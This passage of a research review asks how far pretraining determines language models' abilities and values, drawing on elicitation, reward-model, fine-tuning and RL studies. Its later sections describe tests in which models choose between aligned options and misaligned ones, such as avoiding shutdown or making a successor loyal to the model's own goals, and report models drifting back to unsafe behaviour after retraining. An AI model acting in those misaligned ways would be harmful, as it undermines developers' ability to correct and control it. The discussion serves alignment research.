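When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on the helpfulness task, the labels' accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone with no correct labels to check against would not know when to stop. Increasing the data from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples improved fine-tuning on correct human labels by roughly 10 points, while the simple methods without human labels mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

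These findings are bad for ICM as an algorithm, but they strengthen the case that the base model could already make these judgments. If a few examples with meaningless labels can bring out most of a model's ability to judge helpfulness, that ability must have come from pretraining. The results with larger datasets show that the ability is limited, since a model can still learn things from human labels that it did not learn in pretraining.

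### When the most obvious distinction is the wrong one

All these methods rely on the desired judgment being the most prominent one in the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests in which something else is more prominent. The tests didn't cover ICM, but they included several linear probes and a method that reuses a model's own predictions and takes less compute than ICM.

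In one test, the model was prompted to label political statements by whether they were factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, the researchers added a character who randomly agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these features stand out less.

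The methods were also about as confident on political value claims as on arithmetic, so someone using the labels could not tell from the confidence which claims were ones on which people reasonably disagree.

Coherence can't show whether labels track accuracy or political leaning, because labels based on political leaning also predict one another well and need not contradict each other. A few human labels would expose the mistake if they covered statements that accuracy and political leaning would sort differently. But people want these methods most for questions that they can't answer reliably themselves, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure there could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

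### Reading verdicts from directions and probabilities

Other researchers have tried to read verdicts from a language model without producing any labels, which works well for grammar. They take two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cat sleeps" and "the cat sleep", and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. *UrBLiMP* (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 5,696 pairs of Urdu sentences. The best of 20 models assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability 94.73% of the time, and a base model from Google's Gemma 3 family did about equally well. Human annotators agreed with one another on 96.10% of judgments. Probability is a good guide here because people mostly write sentences that they would judge grammatical.

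What people write about often differs from what they approve of. They write about cruelty at length, for example, without approving of it. An early attempt to find moral judgments in a language model therefore used the model's representations instead of its probabilities. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reports a "moral direction" in BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words, and interprets it as a trace of society's moral norms. A direction here is a way of combining the numbers in a representation into one score, in this case for how acceptable an action is. The result is historically important as evidence that word prediction alone can pick up such norms. The word "biases" in the title is apt, because the norms in a society's writing include some that many of its members reject.

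Canavan and colleagues' results also suggest that a direction that separates good actions from bad ones might instead track something that usually goes with them, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Contrast-consistent search, a well-known probe, looks for a direction in which a statement and its opposite get confident and opposite scores. It reached only 63.0% on truthfulness in Wen and colleagues' tests, and earlier work had shown that it can follow a character's opinion instead of the truth.

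Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model. Their argument uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. They assume that the writers of the training text are experts who choose each token, with a little randomness, to earn some unknown reward. If so, the tokens these experts choose often must be rewarding, and a model that predicts their choices well has implicitly learned the reward.

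Their formula for the reward of one token is

reward = α ln(probability of the token) + V(before) − V(after)

where V estimates the total future reward from a given point in the text, and α is a constant. When we add up the rewards over a whole answer, each V(after) cancels the next token's V(before). What remains is α times the log-probability of the answer, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that last term, so the reward simply prefers the more probable answer.

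The assumption about experts is therefore crucial. If 70% of texts say that coughing can stop a heart attack and 30% say it can't, then with α = 1 the myth gets a reward ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85 higher than the truth. Li and colleagues prove that the model's preferences will be close to the experts' if its probabilities are close to theirs, but this doesn't guarantee expert preferences in a model that learned from ordinary writers. The formula also favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 80%, an answer of 10 tokens has a log-probability of −2.2 and one of 40 tokens has −8.9, however useful the extra detail is.

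The method nevertheless did well on RM-Bench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. It scored 70.2% on average, while the best of four reward models trained on preferences scored 70.1%. It was strong on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%) but not far above guessing on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). However, the probabilities came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model its developers had already post-trained to give the kind of answers people want, so the result does not show that the reward was present after pretraining alone.

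Li and colleagues also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. This gain is also hard to interpret because, as Wen and colleagues point out, Qwen models can improve on such tests even when the rewards are random. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own reward could amplify its biases by rewarding errors that fit what it has learned.

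*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for doubt. The researchers compared two ways of turning the same language model into a reward model. An *explicit* reward model calculates its score from the model's representation of the whole answer. An *implicit* one uses the probability the model gives to the answer, relative to the probability it gave before training. They trained both on the same human-style preference data with the same loss, so the two differed only in how they computed the reward.

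Implicit reward models performed worse when the researchers paraphrased the answers or translated them into another language. They performed as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code, so the weakness is specific to wording. The researchers' analysis shows that this happens because training raises the probability of the particular tokens in an answer. It may not raise the probability of an answer that means the same in other words, and may even lower it. The representations of the two answers can still be close, so an explicit reward model can treat them alike.

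This doesn't directly refute Li and colleagues, because Razin and colleagues trained their rewards on preferences, while Li and colleagues derived theirs from a model without such training. But the dependence on wording should affect both kinds of reward. Suppose 60% of texts reject a myth, split evenly among six wordings, and the other 40% repeat it in one stock phrase. Most writers are right, but the stock phrase is four times as probable as any one correct wording, so a reward based on probability ranks the myth first.

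A developer can get round this by showing the model an answer, asking "Is the answer correct?" and reading the probability of "Yes", which doesn't depend on how many ways there are to word the answer. Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained to work this way share the advantages of explicit reward models. The approach is less reliable without such training. In Li and colleagues' tests it averaged 64.6%, compared with 70.2% for the probability of the answer itself. ICM also has the model answer "True" or "False", and the experiments with random labels suggest that a base model often needs only a few examples to give a useful verdict.

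## How much ability is in place before fine-tuning

A base model can judge which of two replies is more helpful after seeing just a few examples, sometimes even with random labels, so it must have learned most of that judgment in pretraining. Some researchers think the same is true of nearly everything a finished language model can do.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the name *superficial alignment hypothesis* for the idea that a model gets its knowledge and abilities almost entirely from pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a textbook, an advert or an angry forum post, and on this view post-training mainly gets it to write like a helpful assistant. If the hypothesis is right, nearly all of the training could use objectives that need no human judgments, and people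 would have to add only a little at the end.

### A thousand examples, or three

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if fine-tuning only teaches a format, it should need few examples. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 prompts with answers. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They used no reinforcement learning or preference data.

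Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with others on 300 fresh prompts. In 43% of cases they judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's, and in 65% at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Both models had the same pretraining, so the larger number of examples didn't make up for their lower quality.

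People preferred GPT-4's answer outright 57% of the time, which makes the results less impressive. The 1,000 examples also contained more human judgment than their number suggests. Forum users had voted for the Stack Exchange answers, and the researchers filtered them for length and style. They also chose the checkpoint by hand, because perplexity was no guide to the quality of the answers.

For more direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests. At each position in the answers, they gave its base model the preceding text and checked which token it ranked most likely to come next. The base model's top choice matched the tuned model's token in 77.7% of positions, and its top three included that token in 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were mostly words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However"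 and "sorry".

This agreement is easy to overrate because the base model was always given the tuned model's earlier words. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching, the two models would write the same ten tokens in a row only 8% of the time. The differences were also largest near the start of an answer, where they matter most, since an answer that opens with "Here are some" will continue quite differently from one that opens with "I'm sorry".

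Their second experiment avoids this problem. They left the base models untouched and put a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before every request. The text described a helpful, honest assistant and gave three sample answers in a friendly, well-organised style. They called the method URIAL. OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety:

| Base model | No examples | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
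|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

A prompt of about two pages therefore improved two of these models as much as their developers' fine-tuning did. Results were weaker in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), which compares URIAL with the official tuned versions of more models. URIAL performed about as well as the tuned version only for Llama 2 70B and one version of Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did much worse when the user asked a follow-up question, perhaps because none of the sample conversations had one. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for mathematics, programming and tasks that involve taking actions.

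### Scores that keep rising

Mathematics is where the hypothesis ran into trouble. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, pointed out that LIMA and URIAL were tested mostly on chat, where a change of style goes a long way. They fine-tuned base models from three families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores kept rising with more examples, roughly in line with

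score ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, doubling a score would take 16 times as many examples. Such a curve flattens but has no point at which the model has simply learned the format.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. After 100 examples, the models had nearly stopped making formatting mistakes. Their reasoning mistakes kept falling as the number of examples grew, and this decline accounted for most of the improvement. In another test, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first solved 14.7% of new problems and the second 46.5%.

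They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the second copy already had the ability and just needed more examples to use it reliably. Settling this disagreement requires a definition of what it means for an ability to be "in" a model.

### Counting the bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that makes the hypothesis measurable. A task consists of a set of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring answers. The *task complexity* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score:

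C(task, score) = length of the shortest program that reaches the score

The shortest program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would probably be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. If the program could call a pretrained model, without counting the model toward its length, the shortest one that reaches the same score may be much shorter, because it only has to contain what the model lacks. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model holds about the task. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that are complex without a pretrained model are simple with one.

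The definition puts three familiar ways of adapting a model on the same scale.

The program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions. It stores the examples in compressed form and uses the model to unpack them. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit. The number of bits is the pretraining loss on that token, measured in bits instead of nats, so examples that the model already predicts well take up little space.

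The program contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights to add to the model. Suppose one layer has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. At 16 bits per weight, a new table would take about 268 million bits. The simplest adapter stores one column and one row, which multiply together to give a change for every entry in the table. That takes 8,192 numbers, or about 131,000 bits.

Some programs, such as URIAL, store a compressed prompt and put it before each question without changing the model's weights.

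In every case the length includes the Python script that runs the procedure, but not the standard software libraries it uses. For prompts, the script alone takes 3,704 bits.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many programs of each kind on three base models and kept the best score at each length. On a test of school mathematics, the base models alone scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs generally used prompts, and if this one did too, only 654 of its bits, or about 82 bytes, were left for the prompt. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a common measure of overlap with human translations.

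These figures are compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' findings. Reaching 78.4% in mathematics with the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 million bits, the size of one ImageNet photograph. The last six points therefore took about 275 times as many bits as all the improvement before them, and much longer programs hardly raised the score further. Because the definition gives a program length for each score, a model can need a very short program to reach a good score and a much longer one to reach an excellent score.

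The researchers also compared stages of training. The best mathematics score they could get from Olmo 3 7B was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the score, because the model was already close to its best. They conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and post-training makes them easy to reach.

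### What a short program proves

A short program is good evidence that a model already had most of what a task requires. Eighty-two bytes is less than a text message and too little to teach a model arithmetic. The base models also came from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before developers add instructions and worked solutions to the training data, so they did not have that extra preparation.

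The jump from under 30% to 72.2% still exaggerates how much the model's ability changed. A base model that works out the right answer and then invents another question may get no marks. Some of the improvement therefore came from getting the model to put its answer where it would be scored. This is what the hypothesis predicts, but it makes the low starting score a poor measure of what the base model could do.

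Nobody can calculate the true task complexity, because there may always be a shorter program that nobody has found, so the published lengths are upper bounds. This doesn't affect the claim that short programs exist, but it weakens the comparison between stages. The shortest program for the pretrained model might be much shorter than the one the researchers found, as one of their own results suggests. The pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best mathematics score with a program of about 50 billion bits, which is enough to replace every weight in the model. All the training data for the task takes up only about 30 million bits. A program that stored this data and repeated the fine-tuning should produce nearly the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

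The upper bounds are more of a problem for the first half of the definition. No one knows the shortest program that solves the problems without a model, so no one can say how much information pretraining supplied. The 1.1% for random weights shows that these three methods fail without pretraining, but it doesn't show how long that program would have to be.

During post-training, the developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 also used training data for the mathematics and instruction tests. A post-trained model may need only a short program because it was trained for that test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this, and they repeated the comparison on translation and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

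Finally, a short program may take a lot of work to find. A safe's six-digit combination contains only about 20 bits, but a burglar might have to try a million combinations. Task complexity measures only the length of the program, but anyone who wants to replace human judgment also has to do the work of finding it. For mathematics, the researchers could draw on 395,000 training examples. For instruction following, they had a model already trained with reinforcement learning write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts, and kept the correct ones.

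A small change can also be important. *Represented but misread* compares what linear probes can read from a model's representations with what the model answers. In one set of tests, models judged whether statements with and without a "not" were true. The probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training, but several base models gave poor answers. Post-training fixed this by changing how the models used information they already had.

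In another set of tests, which asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average. Again the model contained the information, but its answers often favored the wrong option. Adding 2,000 labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers for newspapers and textbooks but reversed them for chat messages. These results fit the hypothesis fairly well on knowledge, but they don't fit the word "superficial", because a small amount of training determined whether the model's answers reflected the information it contained, and part of the change was in its early layers.

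### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

All of this concerns fine-tuning on examples. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 are also trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answers and training reinforces the attempts that got them right. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, so it could in principle discover methods that are not in its pretraining text.

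In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this question using *pass@k*, a measure that counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

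| | First problem | Second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but with 128 attempts it still solves only one problem, while the base model almost always solves both.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters trailed its trained version on single attempts but led by about 9% when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. When the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest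 school problems it had solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made existing solutions more likely but did not create new ones. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did widen the range of problems it could solve.

A right answer that turns up once in 128 attempts may be of little use to a person with one question, especially if nothing marks it as right. So reinforcement learning does something valuable even if this account is correct. The dispute is about where the solutions come from.

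Reinforcement learning might fail to go further because, if every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems that most need new methods.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They cite an earlier project, ProRL, which had reported progress on puzzles that its base model did badly on, but they wanted a cleaner test. They turned a 2010 computer game, in which players build factories to sort robots, into their own programming language, so no model could have seen solutions in it. Their starting model, which had 4 billion parameters and some prior post-training, solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts.

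The model made no progress with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers then gave partial credit for programs that passed some of the checks, and after about 100 steps switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For roughly 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of problems. Then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. It is hard to describe this training as making existing solutions more likely, unless one counts solutions too rare to appear in any practical number of attempts.

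The new skill had limits. In related tests with simulated bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations, but did poorly on problems that needed a different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics, where accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. It also reports that models that had mastered two skills separately usually could not combine them.

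A controlled experiment explains much of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 operations to solve, and reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length, which the base model could already solve given enough attempts. But when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42%, and the model improved even on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Most of the tests that Yue and colleagues used cover school and competition mathematics, which is plentiful in pretraining text, so reinforcement learning had the least room to improve results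 on them.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how often pretraining included a second kind of story, always in its simplest form. When these stories made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning could not teach the model to solve harder ones of the same kind. At 1% it could, up to the longest problems they tried. Reinforcement learning seems to need some exposure to a kind of problem during pretraining, but a small amount can be enough for it to teach much harder versions.

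Other experiments also show that the starting point matters. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four text-changing operations in a row. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. After a short period of training on worked examples of combined operations, accuracy was 40–48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61%. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports similar gains on combinations of various lengths. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a small base model needed even less preparation. Reinforcement learning improved its reasoning after a few examples that taught only the layout of an answer.

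The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making basic steps more reliable. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution on about one attempt in 1,000. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, but pretraining had already supplied the individual steps.

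Most of these experiments used small models or artificial problems, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would outperform the base model. The experiments are better evidence about how reinforcement learning works than about what the largest models can achieve.

### What counts as most of the work

On the tasks tested so far, most of the information a model learns comes from pretraining. Olmo 3 7B learned from 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage of pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, less than 1% as many. The useful information from post-training may fit in a few kilobytes. Pretraining also supplies most of the component skills behind a model's abilities, though this claim is weaker for long chains of reasoning.

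Fine-tuning makes up a larger share of training when measured by computing power instead of data, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power to obtain very little information. In one of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, a batch contained 128 problems with 8 attempts at each, and an attempt could run to 8,192 tokens. The model could therefore write over 8 million tokens to receive 1,024 verdicts of right or wrong, which carry at most 1,024 bits. For the larger Olmo 3 model, all the later training together still took less time than pretraining. Public figures for the leading commercial models are scarce, and pretraining may not use most of their computing power even though it takes in most of the data.

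The hypothesis is hardest to defend when the measure is people's approval. In 2022 OpenAI reported on InstructGPT, a set of models it had fine-tuned on people's demonstrations and preferences. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In their judgment, a modest amount of human feedback improved the answers more than making the model over 130 times as large.

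Lin and colleagues' scores help explain how this could happen. The tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.47, well above the 3.33 of the untuned 70-billion-parameter version. An untuned model may answer a question with more questions, which is unhelpful in an assistant. But the same 70-billion-parameter model scored 4.74 with URIAL's two-page prompt. It could already give better answers than the smaller model, though people had to write the prompt to get them. InstructGPT is therefore strong evidence that pretraining alone doesn't produce what people approve of, but weak evidence that it leaves out the knowledge they need.

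Judges can also prefer a model that is worse at the task. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o compare their two versions of Llama 3 on mathematics problems, it preferred the one trained on LIMA's examples 84.4% of the time, even though that version got 85% of the problems wrong. It preferred the one trained on mathematics 0.24% of the time. People who don't check the sums could easily make the same choice.

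## How far pretraining sets a model's values and dispositions

An *ability* is something a model can do, and a *disposition* is what it tends to do when it has several options. A model that can write both an honest and a flattering review of a weak business plan has both abilities. If it flatters nine times out of ten, it has a disposition to flatter. A short prompt can bring out an ability the model learned in pretraining, but we can't infer from this how the model will act without the prompt.

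A base model can continue a speech by a saint or a con artist, so it has no single set of dispositions. It makes more sense to ask how it predicts a particular kind of character will behave. The AI assistant is the most important character, because developers later train the model to play it. Novels, films and news reports have described AI systems for decades, often as treacherous, and next-token prediction rewards a model for learning those descriptions.

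### Four models with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether descriptions of AI in pretraining text affect a model's choices. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first learned from ordinary text. For the second, a program removed documents about AI or sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the total, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as mock news articles, research papers and science fiction. The third model's invented documents showed AI systems misbehaving when the stakes were high, while the fourth model's showed them behaving well, often after considering misbehaving.

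The test consisted of 4,174 questions that addressed the model as an AI assistant, described a situation and offered two actions. One action was *misaligned*, meaning it went against what the people in charge wanted. It was also tempting because it would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for instance by avoiding shutdown. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503.

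| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the 45% for ordinary text is better evidence of a weak disposition than of a bad one. Ordinary discussion of AI seems to make the choices worse, since removing it lowered the figure to 31%. Stories about misbehaving AI had little further effect, and none on questions without matching documents.

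The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions they did not cover. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar dangers. The 6% result shows that the model could apply what it had learned to new cases, though these were not very different from the ones in its documents.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical post-training, with over two million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. This did not erase the difference between them. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had learned from good examples.

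Oddly, after post-training, the model pretrained on bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned a kind of bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of it. This can't fully explain the result, because bad examples added only late in pretraining did cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices. Post-training also slightly worsened the choices of the model pretrained on good examples. The safety data in post-training dealt mostly with people misusing a model, such as by asking for dangerous information, and much less with a model deceiving people or seeking power.

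Adding good examples only during roughly the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit of including them throughout. In another version, the researchers trained a finished base model on a further billion tokens, half of them good examples. After post-training, this model made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model given good examples throughout pretraining. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating months of pretraining.

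The models trained with good examples scored slightly lower on seven tests of general ability, by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The drop was larger on one test of everyday physical reasoning, where the score fell from 66% to 55% when the good examples were included throughout pretraining.

These results come from small models choosing between two written options, which is very different from an AI system deciding what to do over hours of work with real tools. A model could learn which option sounds like good AI behaviour and act differently when it isn't given options. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The difference between 45% and 9% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the smaller differences are much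 less certain.

### The same loss with different values

All four models minimised the same next-token loss. Their choices differed because of the other part of the pretraining objective, the data. We can therefore infer little about a model's dispositions from the fact that it learned by next-token prediction, just as we can't infer which myths it will repeat.

Suppose ordinary text contains 100 stories in which an AI could avoid shutdown by lying, and it lies in 45 of them. If we add 400 such stories in which the AI tells the truth, the share of lies falls to 45/500, or 9%. A model with the lowest possible loss on these stories would match that share, so its prediction would fall from 45% to 9% without any change to the loss function.

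Suppose an AI lies in 45 of 100 stories. Adding 400 more stories in which it lies raises the share to 445 of 500, or 89%, but the real model given bad examples reached only 51%. The models evidently did more than copy how often AI systems misbehave in their training text. Tice and colleagues say they lack clear explanations for several of their findings, so a developer can't yet predict a model's dispositions by counting stories.

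In this experiment, the text stands in for human judgment, and someone had to decide what counted as good behaviour in it. The researchers used language models to write nearly 15 million documents, far more than people could have written or checked. Most of these models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had already been post-trained on human preferences. People never judged the new model's own choices, but it learned from text written mostly by models trained on such judgments.

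### Scoring the text during pretraining

A developer can also use human preferences to score ordinary pretraining text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this to get models to avoid offensive language, avoid personal information, and write Python code that follows the official style guide. Paying people to score billions of tokens would have cost too much, so programs did the scoring. A classifier trained on online comments estimated how offensive each sentence was, and other programs searched for personal details such as phone numbers or checked the code against the style guide.

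They compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that used the scores. One dropped documents with low scores. Another, called *unlikelihood training*, penalised the model for giving a high probability to words in low-scoring sentences. If the model gives such a word probability p, the penalty is proportional to −ln(1 − p), which is 2.30 when p is 90% and 0.11 when p is 10%. Two more objectives gave high-scoring text more weight in the loss.

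The best method overall was *conditional training*. A program puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of every sentence, and the model learns to predict the marked text with the usual loss. The developer then prompts the finished model with the "good" marker.

Suppose 80 of 100 writers continue a passage politely and 20 add an insult. An ordinary model with the lowest possible loss gives the insult a probability of 20%. If a classifier marks the polite sentences "good" before training and makes no mistakes, the probability of the insult after "good" would be zero, although the model would still learn which insult people use. If the classifier misses 2 of the 20 insults, 82 sentences are marked "good" and 2 of them are insulting, so the probability is 2/82, or about 2.4%. The model can therefore learn from text that people dislike without producing it by default, but how reliably it avoids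 producing such text depends on how well the classifier recognises it.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity of the models' writing, as estimated by the classifier, from 1.41% to 0.11%. It also kept performance close to that of ordinary pretraining on language tasks, but not on writing working code. Dropping low-scoring documents often reduced unwanted content nearly as much, but it harmed general ability more in two of the three tasks.

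The most successful method kept next-token prediction and changed the training text. The methods that altered the loss did worse overall, though models given unlikelihood training were the best at resisting attempts to provoke offensive language. This fits the results of Tice and colleagues and suggests that developers may not need a new loss to bring human preferences into pretraining.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether introducing the markers later is enough. A model that had the markers throughout training produced about 1.3 pieces of personal information per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 when it had them only for the second half and 2.3 when it had them only for the last tenth. The models that had the markers from the start were also more resistant when another language model searched for prompts that would make them produce unwanted text. After ten rounds, their writing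 contained about as much personal information as that of a model given the markers late did after one round, though their answers still got worse with each round.

Late training therefore looks less effective here than in the experiments with stories about AI, but the tests differ. A model has to avoid thousands of different slips to keep personal information out of free writing, whereas the questions about AI only required it to pick the better of two options. Korbak and colleagues' models also had only 124 million parameters, and the same programs scored both the training text and the results. If a model learned to write insults that the classifier missed, the test would have missed them too.

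### Resistance to retraining

Pretraining could matter even more if its effects tend to come back after post-training, as Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They use *elasticity* to mean that a model resists moving away from what it learned in pretraining, and that after post-training it quickly moves back if someone fine-tunes it in the opposite direction.

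Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. They ask what happens to the model's fit to two earlier datasets when a little new data disturbs it. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the damage is inversely proportional to the size of each dataset, so that

size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for both datasets

One analogy compares further fine-tuning to pulling on two springs joined end to end. The weaker spring stretches more, and the larger dataset corresponds to the stiffer spring. Olmo 3 7B learned from about 130 times as many tokens in the first stage of pretraining as in post-training. If damage is inversely proportional to dataset size, further fine-tuning would do about 130 times as much damage to what the model learned in post-training as to what it learned in that first stage.

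The proof treats the model as if it learned from all the data together, so it ignores the order of training, which matters in practice. Tice and colleagues found that good examples changed a base model's choices more when they came late in training, even with only about a tenth as many, so the number of examples alone can't explain how firmly a disposition takes hold.

Ji and colleagues tested a model's resistance to fine-tuning by saving three copies of it at successive points in the process. They trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The difference ranged from a negligible 0.0002 to 0.096. The earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict, which would also explain the pattern.

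To test whether models return to their old behaviour, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned them on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but got worse faster, and ended up less safe than those trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

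Training on unsafe examples would make a model less safe even if it had no tendency to revert, so the drop in safety alone is weak evidence of such a tendency. The speed of the drop and its later slowdown are better evidence. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test the theory across all of pretraining and post-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the same idea to single examples and suggests that a model is most likely to revert when it trains on examples that differ sharply from what it would have predicted.

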